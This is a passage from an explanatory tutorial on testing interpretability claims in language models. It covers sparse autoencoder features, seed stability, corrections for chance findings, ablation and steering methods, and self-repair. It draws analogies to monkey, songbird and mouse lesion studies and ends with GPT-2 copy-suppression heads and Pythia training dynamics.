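which satisfies the constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 with $u$. Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to about 0.31. The concept score fell only slightly, to 0.64, and the editing score to 0.68, so this freedom explains only part of the result.

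The frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for labels, because a label describes when a feature is active, and training can still adjust that freely if only the decoder is random. With the encoder weights fixed, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. That is still a lot for features whose activity patterns are largely random, but far fewer than with full training.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activity from 3,200 known features and checked whether SAEs recovered them. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of them, mostly the common ones, though they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but this advantage didn't carry over to real language models. Accurate reconstruction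 therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the tests, and suggest that a new SAE would be more convincing if it clearly beat the random baselines.

### Training the SAE again

An SAE starts with random weights set by a number called the seed. If SAEs with different seeds find different features in the same model, it is hard to call any one set *the* features of that model.

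In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained from different random seeds, each with 32,768 features. As they added seeds, the number of features found in only one SAE fell slowly, and the trend suggested that some would always remain. Frequently active features tended to appear in all nine SAEs, though some unshared features were also very active.

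*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. It counted two features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When trained on a standard text collection, the SAEs shared 54% of their features for GPT-2, 22% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 11% for one with 8 billion. Short training may partly explain the low figures. Cho and colleagues used 100 to 150 million tokens, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training makes SAEs more alike.

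Cho and colleagues suspected that the problem came from training SAEs on text unfamiliar to the model, so they also trained some on text the model had written itself. In all five models they compared, these SAEs agreed more across seeds than those trained on instruction data, but less than those trained on the standard collection. So unfamiliar text is at most part of the explanation.

Features reappeared more often in a larger study. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. By the same 0.7 standard, a feature from one SAE reappeared on average in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

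The unstable features, those that reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs, were less important. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when four unstable features were removed for every stable one. Of their labels, 39% mentioned substrings (parts of words), compared with 11% for stable features. GPT-5 could predict with 88% accuracy whether a feature was stable from its label alone.

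Although the unstable features rarely reappeared individually, together they occupied much the same part of the model's activity space in each SAE. A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

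The highest similarity between any feature in one set and any in the other is 0.67, so none count as shared. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space with different axes, much as two maps of a town can have grids at different angles.

This is a good answer to the claim that unstable features are just noise, but it doesn't show that their labels are right. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, the shared subspace covers about 60% of the available dimensions, far too many to describe with one phrase. If a deception feature appears with one seed and not another, the model's activity may still contain the information, but the researcher has little reason to treat that direction as the model's own unit. Hu and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better to explain a larger structure.

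Dictionary size raises a similar problem. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Leask and colleagues showing that features change with the size of the SAE. A "math" feature in a small SAE might correspond to separate algebra and geometry features in a larger one. Both descriptions can be accurate, so this is stronger evidence against treating "math" as a basic unit than against using it as a label.

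Researchers can also use repeated runs to build a better SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and rebuilt GPT-2's activity about as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature's reappearance doesn't make its label correct.

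### Chance hits among 65,536 features

Suppose a researcher looks for a lying feature in an SAE with 65,536 features. She compares each feature's activity on passages with and without lies and keeps those with $p$ below 0.001, which means that a feature unrelated to lying would show such a large difference less than once in a thousand tests. Even if no feature has anything to do with lying, she should expect

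$$65{,}536 \times 0.001 \approx 66$$

hits. Some of these will have top examples that seem to fit, particularly if she already has the word "lying" in mind.

Brain scans divide the brain into thousands of small volumes called voxels, and neuroscientists often test each one, so some voxels can appear to respond by chance. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues reported scanning a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people and asking it what emotions the people were feeling. A few voxels in the fish appeared to respond, but none did after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

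The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false hit below 5%, the researcher would require $p$ below $0.05 / 65{,}536$, or about 0.0000008. Some neuroimaging researchers objected that strict corrections like this one make small studies miss real effects. A common compromise limits the expected share of false hits on the final list instead. If 34 features have $p$ below 0.000026, chance would account for about 1.7 of them, or 5%, which may be acceptable for a list of candidates.

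She can also test the candidates on new passages. Suppose 100 features pass the original threshold of 0.001, so about 66 are probably false. If she retests them all on fresh text with a threshold of 0.01, fewer than one of the false ones should pass on average. If each real feature has a 90% chance of passing, she keeps about 31 of the 34 real ones. The new passages should come from different stories, because passages from the same story may share the same chance patterns.

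New text also gives a fair estimate of how strong an effect is. Suppose she uses 50 passages with lies and 50 without, and none of the 65,536 features is related to lying. If the features' activity is roughly normal and independent, the best one would typically have a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.9, which counts as a large effect, but its expected $d$ on new passages is zero.

Using the same data to choose a result and measure it is called circular analysis, or double dipping. In 2009 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues found it in 42% of 134 brain-scanning papers from leading journals. The same year, Edward Vul and colleagues argued that it had produced implausibly high correlations between brain activity and personality or emotion. Some of the criticized researchers replied that they had corrected for multiple tests when choosing voxels, so the relationships were real even if the reported correlations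 were too high. That is a fair defense of the claim that an effect exists, but a researcher building a lie detector also needs to know how large the effect is.

Shuffling labels is another way to account for the search. The researcher randomly reassigns "lie" and "no lie" to the 100 passages, repeats the entire search, and records the best feature's $d$. After a thousand shuffles, she can see how large the best $d$ tends to be when the labels mean nothing. In this example, it would exceed about 1.0 in only 5% of the shuffles, so her real candidate's $d$ should be higher than 1.0.

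*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this idea to whole interpretability methods. A researcher applies the same method to many null models, such as models with random weights or only partial training, and scores each one the same way. If the real model scores higher than each of 99 null models, the $p$-value is 1/100. The $p$-value depends on the choice of null model, since outscoring models with random weights is easier than outscoring partially trained ones that already have features for common words.

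These methods only guard against chance findings. Ma and colleagues' supposed reasoning features could pass any statistical correction and hold up on new solutions, because phrases such as "Let's break down" really are more common in worked solutions than on web pages.

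## Step four: change the unit and see whether the model uses it

A feature can follow a concept on new text, reappear with every seed and survive a correction for chance, yet have no effect on the model's output. The invented feature in step one, for example, predicted refusals without causing them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that records of a model's normal activity don't, in general, determine what changing a unit would do.

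Hu and colleagues cite work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task didn't require. They also cite a study in which how accurately researchers could read a property from a model's activity poorly predicted how much the model's behavior depended on it.

Researchers therefore have to change the unit. Neuroscientists have run experiments like this for decades, and two of them show how the result can mislead. Silencing part of the brain may have little effect even though the animal normally uses that part, or a large effect even though the animal can do without it.

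### Decision signals in monkeys

Area LIP, in the parietal cortex, helps direct attention and eye movements. While a monkey decides which way a pattern is moving, many LIP cells gradually raise or lower their firing rate, and they do so faster when the motion is stronger. This looks like a running total of the evidence. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the decision depends on this activity.

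Two monkeys watched a pattern drift for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to report its overall direction. Katz and colleagues recorded 200 cells in LIP and 157 in area MT, which responds to visual motion. They compared trials that had identical patterns but ended in different choices, to separate how a cell's activity relates to the choice from how it responds to the pattern. A cell's choice probability is the chance that a random trial ending in one choice produced more spikes than a random trial ending in the other, so 0.5 means no relationship. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

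They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences cells, next to electrodes that confirmed the cells had stopped firing. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to direction fell by 68.5%. It recovered when the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the screen that the silenced cells didn't cover, so tiredness or distraction didn't explain the drop. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by only 3.7%, statistically indistinguishable from no change. LIP therefore seemed to matter much less than MT, even though its activity followed the monkeys' choices more closely.

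The drug did affect behavior in another task, where the monkeys chose freely between two remembered targets. Silencing LIP on one side of the brain made them choose targets on the opposite side of space about 9% less often. Katz and colleagues suggested that the decision signals in LIP might be feedback from other areas or a result of the monkeys' long training.

They also considered whether other areas were compensating for the silenced LIP. In six further sessions they put both targets on the affected side, where the LIP in the other hemisphere should be less able to compensate, and silencing still had no clear effect. They also saw no sign of recovery within or across sessions.

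Yang Zhou and David Freedman disputed the conclusion with a later experiment, described in UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*. Monkeys reported a direction of motion by looking at a spot of a particular color. Silencing LIP impaired their judgments, which returned to normal when the drug wore off. Freedman argued that the 2016 study had tested LIP's role in planning eye movements, and that LIP is more involved in interpreting what the monkey sees. Katz and colleagues had acknowledged a related limitation: the cells they silenced covered the location of one of the targets, and they hadn't tried placing the moving pattern there.

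The other reply was about compensation. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in four monkeys and analyzed the first 100 trials separately. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. After the first silencing, all four chose the target on the affected side less often. In sessions that began with a clear bias, they chose correctly about 60% of the time when the correct target was on the affected side, and 80–100% of the time when it was on the other side.

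The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the cells were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also shrank from one session to the next. A typical session in the 2016 study had about 400 trials, so its average could have included many trials after such a bias had faded. That doesn't explain why Katz and colleagues saw no change within sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the 2016 study silenced too few of the relevant cells, letting nearby cells compensate sooner.

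This is good evidence that LIP influences these choices, and that an animal may use a part of the brain even if silencing it has no lasting effect. It is weaker evidence that LIP adds up the evidence for a decision, because the main effect was a bias against one side and the effects on sensitivity were inconsistent. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the working LIP in the other hemisphere also represents the evidence for both choices, so one should expect a bias. If so, silencing LIP in one hemisphere can't distinguish a loss of evidence from a preference for the other side of space.

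### A songbird region that the song can do without

Adult male zebra finches sing a learned courtship song. The brain region HVC is essential for the song and controls its timing. HVC receives input from a smaller region called Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) destroyed Nif in five birds. When the birds resumed singing two days later, their song was much the same as before. In five other birds, they silenced Nif with the drug muscimol. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were severely degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC.

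Injecting the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug probably hadn't spread to HVC. Otchy and colleagues also recorded HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, HVC's activity dropped immediately and recovered over the following hours. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing by the third. HVC activity changed more in birds that lost more of Nif.

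HVC therefore seems to need Nif's input to work normally, but it doesn't seem to need any information about the song that only Nif has. When the input disappears, HVC cells may become more excitable until they can work without it. A simulated chain of neurons recovered this way, but the experiment didn't establish that real HVC cells do. Otchy and colleagues call a role like Nif's permissive. A region with an instructive role would supply information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks.

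They found the same contrast in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart. Silencing a small part of the motor cortex badly disrupted the skill, but the rats kept the skill after a much larger part was destroyed. Neither the rats nor the birds practiced between the damage and the next test, so relearning is an unlikely explanation.

Recovery alone doesn't prove that a part was unnecessary, though. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that permanently muting many inhibitory cells in HVC itself disrupted song for 30 to 90 days. The birds eventually sang a song very similar to their original one, although some HVC activity remained abnormal.

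How researchers intervene also matters. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, brief light stimulation of Nif's connections in HVC during singing left the song unchanged in four birds.

### Five ways to change a unit

A language model's weights stay fixed during these tests, so the model can't gradually recover from a change, and researchers can undo any change exactly. But removing a unit can disrupt later components that don't use its information, and other components can still compensate for the loss. How likely either effect is depends partly on what researchers put in the unit's place.

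| Change | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: set the unit to zero | Whether the model needs the unit's entire contribution on these inputs | The unit may never be at zero normally |
| Mean ablation: set it to its average | Whether the model needs the unit to vary from input to input | The average may also be a value it never has |
| Resampled ablation: use its value from another, randomly chosen input | Whether the model needs the value that belongs to this input | The value is normal but may not fit the rest of the activity |
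| Steering: raise or lower it by a chosen amount | Whether the change is enough to produce a behavior | Strong steering can go far beyond the unit's natural range |
| Activation patching: use its value from a chosen second input | Whether the unit carries something that distinguishes the two inputs | The result depends on the pair, and the mixed activity may never occur naturally |

For example, suppose a neuron's activity is 4 on questions and 6 on statements, and a later component works only if the neuron is above 3. Zero ablation breaks the later component on every sentence, much as silencing Nif disrupted HVC. Mean ablation sets the neuron to 5, which keeps the component working but removes the difference between questions and statements. Resampling sets the neuron to 4 or 6, both normal values, but it may now have its question value while the rest of the model is processing a statement.

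Zero is usually a safer choice than the mean for an SAE feature, because most features are inactive on most tokens. If a feature has a strength of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.1, a value it never has.

If ablating a unit removes a behavior without damaging the model more generally, the unit was necessary for that behavior on the inputs tested. Patching can test both necessity and sufficiency if researchers do it in both directions. Suppose a model answers "Rome" if either of two components carries the information that the question is about Italy. Patching one of them from a run about Italy into a run about France is then enough to produce "Rome". But replacing only that component in the run about Italy doesn't change the answer, because the other still carries the information. If the model needs both components, the results are reversed, and each component is necessary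 but not sufficient. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that patching results can depend on how researchers construct the second input and score the output.

Researchers who steer a unit should compare the strength they use with the unit's natural range. Guo and colleagues predicted the effect of steering from how a model's output responds to a very small change. When they steered at about a feature's highest observed strength, nearly all the predictions had the right direction. At five times that strength, most actual effects differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. Very strong steering may therefore reveal little about what a feature normally does.

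### Self-repair

Other components can make up for a missing one within a single run of the model, without any learning. Rushing and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, removed attention heads and found that later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied across inputs.

Suppose a head normally adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer. When a researcher removes it, later components add 2 points more than before, so the score falls by only 1. If she also holds those components at their original values, the score falls by 3. The 3-point drop measures what the head contributes directly in normal use, which is what someone needs to know to explain an answer. Someone who wants to stop a behavior by deleting the head needs the 1-point drop, because it measures what the model loses without the head.

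Removing several components together can reveal a backup. *Methods matter* gives the example of monkeys, which can control eye movements through either the frontal eye field or a deeper structure, the superior colliculus. Permanent damage to one causes only temporary problems, but damage to both causes lasting ones. A researcher who tested them only one at a time might conclude that neither mattered.

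### Selective units that networks can do without

Before SAEs, researchers debated whether the most selective neurons in image networks were also the most important. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) described the evidence as mixed in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues had found, using single-unit ablation and other methods, that networks with more selective units did no better on new images and sometimes did worse.

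Zhou and colleagues found that removing selective units did reduce accuracy on particular classes of image, though not always on the class the unit responded to most strongly. Accuracy on other classes could rise at the same time and hide the loss from the overall score. When Amjad and colleagues removed many units cumulatively, selectivity appeared useful after all.

Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that removing one unit has little effect if others duplicate it. It also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training instead. They measured each unit's selectivity as

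$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. (They also added a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They then trained networks to classify images while also keeping the average score low, or high.

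In one network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. In another, reducing it by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. The experiments also checked whether the selectivity had moved from single units to combinations of units, and it mostly hadn't.

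These results are strong evidence that such networks can learn to classify images without highly selective units. But an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has.

### Do the scores that find features predict their effects?

People usually choose SAE features whose activity correlates with a behavior, then try to change the behavior by steering or removing those features. Guo and colleagues tested how well this works in four language models on eleven kinds of task, such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic.

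When Gemma 2 9B was completing a sentence about the language people in Turkey commonly speak, it gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first for this task barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the model's activity much less. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterward as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

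For a broader test, they fitted a straight line across prompts for each feature, relating its direction's score at the last token to the probability of the answer. The slope predicts how much raising the feature should change that probability. The predictions were far too large. For features chosen for their steep slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the actual effect of slight steering.

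Their alternative uses the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the output responds to a small change in each activity value. Let $F$ be the output and $\Delta$ the planned change to the activity $x$. The predicted effect, averaged over prompts, is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \cdot \nabla F(x)\right]$$

If the output rises by 0.1 for each unit of a feature's strength, removing a feature with a strength of 3 should lower the output by about 0.3. One backward pass per prompt, the same kind of calculation used in training, gives this rate for every feature at once.

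When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect 91–97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for the slopes. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the slopes because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the slopes used only the last token. In three of the four models, the slope predicted almost no effect for around a third of the selected features where the gradient did predict one, mostly because these features were never active on the last token.

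The choice of score also affected which features looked most promising. In 28 comparisons, the gradient identified the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, the statistical ranking 3 times and the slope once. On new prompts, groups of features chosen by gradient also had larger effects than groups chosen by correlation or slope for every model and task, and larger effects than groups chosen by the statistical ranking in three of the four models.

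Ordinary scores are still useful for finding candidates, as Guo and colleagues recommend. Using the gradient to decide which candidates to test takes little compute. But the gradient estimates only the size and direction of an effect, so a feature that disrupts everything the model does would also get a high score.

### When the SAE stands in for the model

A researcher can remove feature $j$ by subtracting only its contribution from the model's own activity, as Guo and colleagues did:

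$$x' = x - f_j\, d_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the feature's strength and $d_j$ is its direction. Alternatively, she can replace the activity with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the feature. This method adds the SAE's errors to the test, so the model may already be failing before she removes the feature.

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) measured how much damage the rebuilt activity does by itself. The study substituted it for Llama-3-8B's original activity, one layer at a time, and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones. The loss in the table measures how badly the model predicts the actual next token, so lower is better. Guessing evenly among all tokens would score 17.0.

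| Where the SAE replaces the activity | Same top prediction as the original | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original model) | – | 5.3 |
| Layer 30 | 67% | 6.2 |
| Layer 24 | 47% | 7.9 |
| Layer 20 | 36% | 8.7 |
| Layer 12 | 15% | 12.1 |
| Layer 4 | 1% | 15.7 |

In one prompt, the premises were that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira, a violinist, is a musician, and the model had to give the last word of the conclusion. The original model predicted "silent", as did the version with layer 24 rebuilt. With layer 12 rebuilt, the model predicted an exclamation mark. The early-layer SAEs were less accurate, and later layers amplified their errors.

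Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose a test for whether an SAE preserves enough of the model's predictions. It sets an upper limit on the original model's loss by adding three quantities: the loss with rebuilt activity, the average difference between the two losses, and a penalty for features that were missing from an earlier sample of text. At layer 30 the sum is

$$6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 \approx 7.2$$

before an allowance for sampling error. At layer 4 it is 26.3, which is worse than guessing. Layers 4 to 16 would fail however much text the researchers used, while layers 20 to 30 can pass.

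The test is easy to pass, since layer 20 can pass even though the rebuilt version agrees with the original's top prediction only 36% of the time. The test also covers only predictions, so an SAE could pass with every label wrong. However, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept a fixed number of the strongest features in every SAE, even those that don't normally work that way, which may have made some SAEs look worse than they are. The layer made much less difference in GPT-2.

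Subtracting a feature from the model's own activity avoids these errors, but it leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to capture. If that remainder contains information about the concept, the model can still use it. A small effect then shows only that the model didn't need the feature, and it may still have needed the information.

### A worked example with controls

Suppose researchers have a feature labeled "order of events". When they remove it by setting it to zero, the model's accuracy at telling which of two events came first falls from 90% to 60%. For comparison, they remove a random feature whose removal changes the model's activity by the same amount, and accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. They also remove the original feature while the model does an unrelated task, choosing which of two words rhymes with a third.

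| Task | Nothing removed | "Order of events" removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event came first? | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| Which word rhymes? | 80% | 55% | Not tested |

Changing the labeled feature lowers the model's score on the first task by 30 points, while a change of the same size to a random feature lowers it by 5, so the labeled feature matters for that task. One random feature is a weak comparison, however. It would be better to test 100 random features that are active about as often as the labeled one and count how many lower the score by 30 points or more.

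The result doesn't show that the feature is specific to the order of events, because removing it also lowers the rhyme score by 25 points. The two drops differ by only 5 points. If we treat the four scores as independent, with 500 questions in each test, the margin of error on that difference is about 7.5 points either way.

Even this small difference disappears after accounting for guessing. Both tasks have two options, so guessing would score 50%. On the order of events, the model's accuracy was 40 points above guessing and fell by 30 points, or 75% of that margin. On rhymes, it was 30 points above guessing and fell by 25, or 83%.

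The empty cell in the table could change the conclusion. If removing the random feature also cut the rhyme score to 60%, the rhyming task would be easy to disrupt. Removing the labeled feature would then lower the score by only 5 points more than removing the random one, compared with 25 points more on the order of events, which would be a good sign of specificity. If removing the random feature cut the rhyme score only to 76%, the extra losses would be 21 points on rhymes and 25 on the order of events, which would be little sign of specificity.

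Setting an SAE feature to zero changes nothing where the feature is already inactive, so this one must be active somewhere in the rhyming questions, and the researchers should check where. If it is active on the phrase "which of these two", a better label might be "choice between two options". In that case, removing the feature should also hurt questions about which of two cities is larger, but do much less damage when the model has to put events in order without being offered a choice.

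If accuracy instead fell to 60% on questions about the order of events but stayed near its original level on questions about cities and rhymes, the original label would be much more plausible. Researchers used the same reasoning about patients who had lost one ability and kept another. The result still wouldn't show what the feature does with the order of events, such as whether it stores the dates or compares them.

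## Step five: find out which job the unit does in a circuit

In the chip study from step one, Jonas and Kording (2017, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*) used the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles. In one experiment, they simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the game's first frame.

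Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,560 were vital to all three games, 200 to two of them and 186 to only one. Disabling any of the rest made no difference. Transistors make up simple parts such as adders, which any program can use. Someone who didn't know this might call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor" because Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that won't start without it.

Suppose forcing one transistor on stops the chip from carrying a 1 at one place in a sum. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games tested that needs that carry before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails. A fourth game might need it too, and Jonas and Kording thought their results were unlikely to generalize to other games. On the claim scale in step one, the transistor is necessary for a capacity in the situations tested (level 5), but the experiment doesn't show which operation it performs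 (level 4).

Recording the transistors didn't help much either. The activity of a few depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, but Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors weren't directly related to brightness.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" says that disabling transistors would have been far more informative if the researchers could also have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. For example, they could run a short program that only adds numbers. Disabling a transistor specific to the game Donkey Kong wouldn't affect this program, while disabling one that helps with carrying would cause errors in exactly the sums that need a carry.

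### Two sides of a mouse's motor cortex

While a mouse waits to make a movement it has planned, cells in the premotor cortex on both sides of its brain are active in a way that predicts the movement. Hu and colleagues describe three ways the brain could maintain this activity, and use experiments by Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, to show how researchers can tell them apart. In their simplest forms, the three make different predictions:

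| Organization | After briefly silencing one side | After cutting the connection between the sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each side maintains the plan entirely by itself | The silenced side loses the plan | Both sides keep the plan |
| Neither side can maintain the plan without the other | Both sides lose the plan | Both sides lose the plan |
| Each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other | The silenced side recovers the plan | Both sides keep the plan |

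Li and colleagues found that the silenced side quickly recovered its detailed pattern of activity. In mice with a severed corpus callosum, the fibers that join the two hemispheres, each side could still maintain the activity. Only the last organization in the table predicts both results.

They also silenced both sides at once, and the activity didn't recover before the end of the wait. This counts against the possibility that a different part of the brain stores the plan and sends it back to whichever side has lost it.

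Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, that the organization differs between mice. They recorded both sides of the frontal cortex while mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right. In many mice, each side kept the plan while the researchers silenced the other. In others, silencing the left side wiped out the plan on the right, and the plan didn't come back after the silencing ended. Silencing the right side in these mice had little effect on the left.

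The pole had touched the whiskers on the mouse's right, which send signals mainly to the left side of the brain. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on their left, the right side tended to drive the left. So the finding that the left side drives the right holds for some mice trained on one version of the task, but doesn't describe the left premotor cortex in general.

### Testing rival jobs

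A researcher can find out which job a unit does by listing at least two jobs it might do and running an intervention that should have a different result for each.

Suppose better controls have confirmed that removing step four's "order of events" feature mainly hurts answers to questions about which event came first. The feature might store the dates of the events, or it might compare dates that the model stores elsewhere. Either would explain the result. To distinguish them, we can test the model on questions such as "In what year did the bridge open?" Removing the feature should hurt these answers too if it stores dates, but not if it only compares them.

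If the model does get the years right, that is good evidence against storage, but it doesn't confirm comparison. The test can only separate the jobs that someone has thought of, and the feature might do a different one, such as registering the word "first" in the question.

### From "negative" heads to copy suppression

Later work gave GPT-2 small's "negative" heads a job that the researchers who first studied them had not thought of. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how this model completes text such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives every possible next token a score, and it scored the indirect object above the subject ("John") 99.3% of the time.

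Wang and colleagues proposed a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the remaining one. They traced this procedure to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, and others use this to steer attention away from it. "Name mover" heads at the end of the sentence then attend to "Mary", giving it a large weight when they gather information, and raise its score.

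To find the heads that directly affect the final scores, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's contribution with the one it makes on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing any of three name movers made the model favor "Mary" less. But replacing head 10.7 or head 11.10 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) made the model favor "Mary" more, so these two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

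Negative name mover heads attend to names, as name mover heads do, but lower the score of the name they attend to. In 98% of the cases tested, that name was among the five tokens whose scores the head lowered most, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues, who named these heads, guessed that they help the model hedge its predictions, so that its loss is lower when it is wrong.

All of this evidence came from one kind of sentence. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more general job for head 10.7. Earlier layers often predict that a word from the text will appear again. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they might predict "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely.

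This explanation should also hold for text without names, so McDougall and colleagues tested it on web pages like those GPT-2 learned from. They took the 5% of predictions that the head affected most and sampled cases where removing the head made the model's prediction worse. In 80% of these cases, earlier layers had strongly predicted a word already in the text, and the head attended to that word and lowered its score.

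The head's weights supported the same conclusion. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token should make it one of the ten whose scores the head lowers most. In a simplified calculation, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended to a token most strongly when earlier layers were predicting that token.

Finally, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If $D_{\text{copy}}$ is the average change when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{none}}$ is the average change when the head's whole direct contribution is gone, the share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

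$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy}}}{D_{\text{none}}} = 76.9\%$$

This also explains the original result. Head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" because the name movers predict it and it appears earlier in the sentence. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, the two negative heads suppressed "Mary" less, which we wouldn't expect if head 10.7 simply opposed the right answer. This reduction in suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair described in step four.

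"Negative" still fairly describes the head's effect on these sentences, but "name mover" is too narrow, because the head also suppresses words that aren't names. The guess about hedging may also be partly right, since the head makes GPT-2 less overconfident on general text, though McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a side effect. They don't explain exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a word, and they found only weaker signs of copy suppression in the Pythia family of models.

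The old label is still in use. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 calls head 10.7 a "Negative name mover (subject suppressor)". "Subject suppressor" is wrong even by the original account, because the subject is "John" and suppressing "John" would help the model choose "Mary".

### When a job changes during training

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied the same task in Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training. For a period early in training, the models preferred the repeated name. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model favored the right name only 31.7% of the time, even though its predictions on general text were steadily improving.

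Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that contributed to this mistake, then tested them on separate prompts. When they replaced the heads' output with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the models favored the right name more. This result doesn't show whether the heads copy the name they read at its first mention or raise the repeated name's score for some other reason.

To separate these, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information that the heads took from the first mention of "John" with information from a prompt that had the other name in that position. If the heads copy that information, their contribution should shift toward the substituted name, and it did in all four models tested. The label "copying" therefore has much stronger support than the ablation alone would give it.

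They also disrupted all the activity at the second "John" in several layers. The table shows the right name's average score minus the repeated name's, so a positive number means the right name scored higher on average.

| Stage of training | Normal model | Activity at the second "John" replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Early, at the lowest point | −0.75 | 0.20 |
| End of training | 3.79 | −0.33 |

The same disruption helps the early model but ruins the finished one. Replacing the activity with random numbers of the same overall size had almost the same effects, so these effects don't depend on inserting a particular name.

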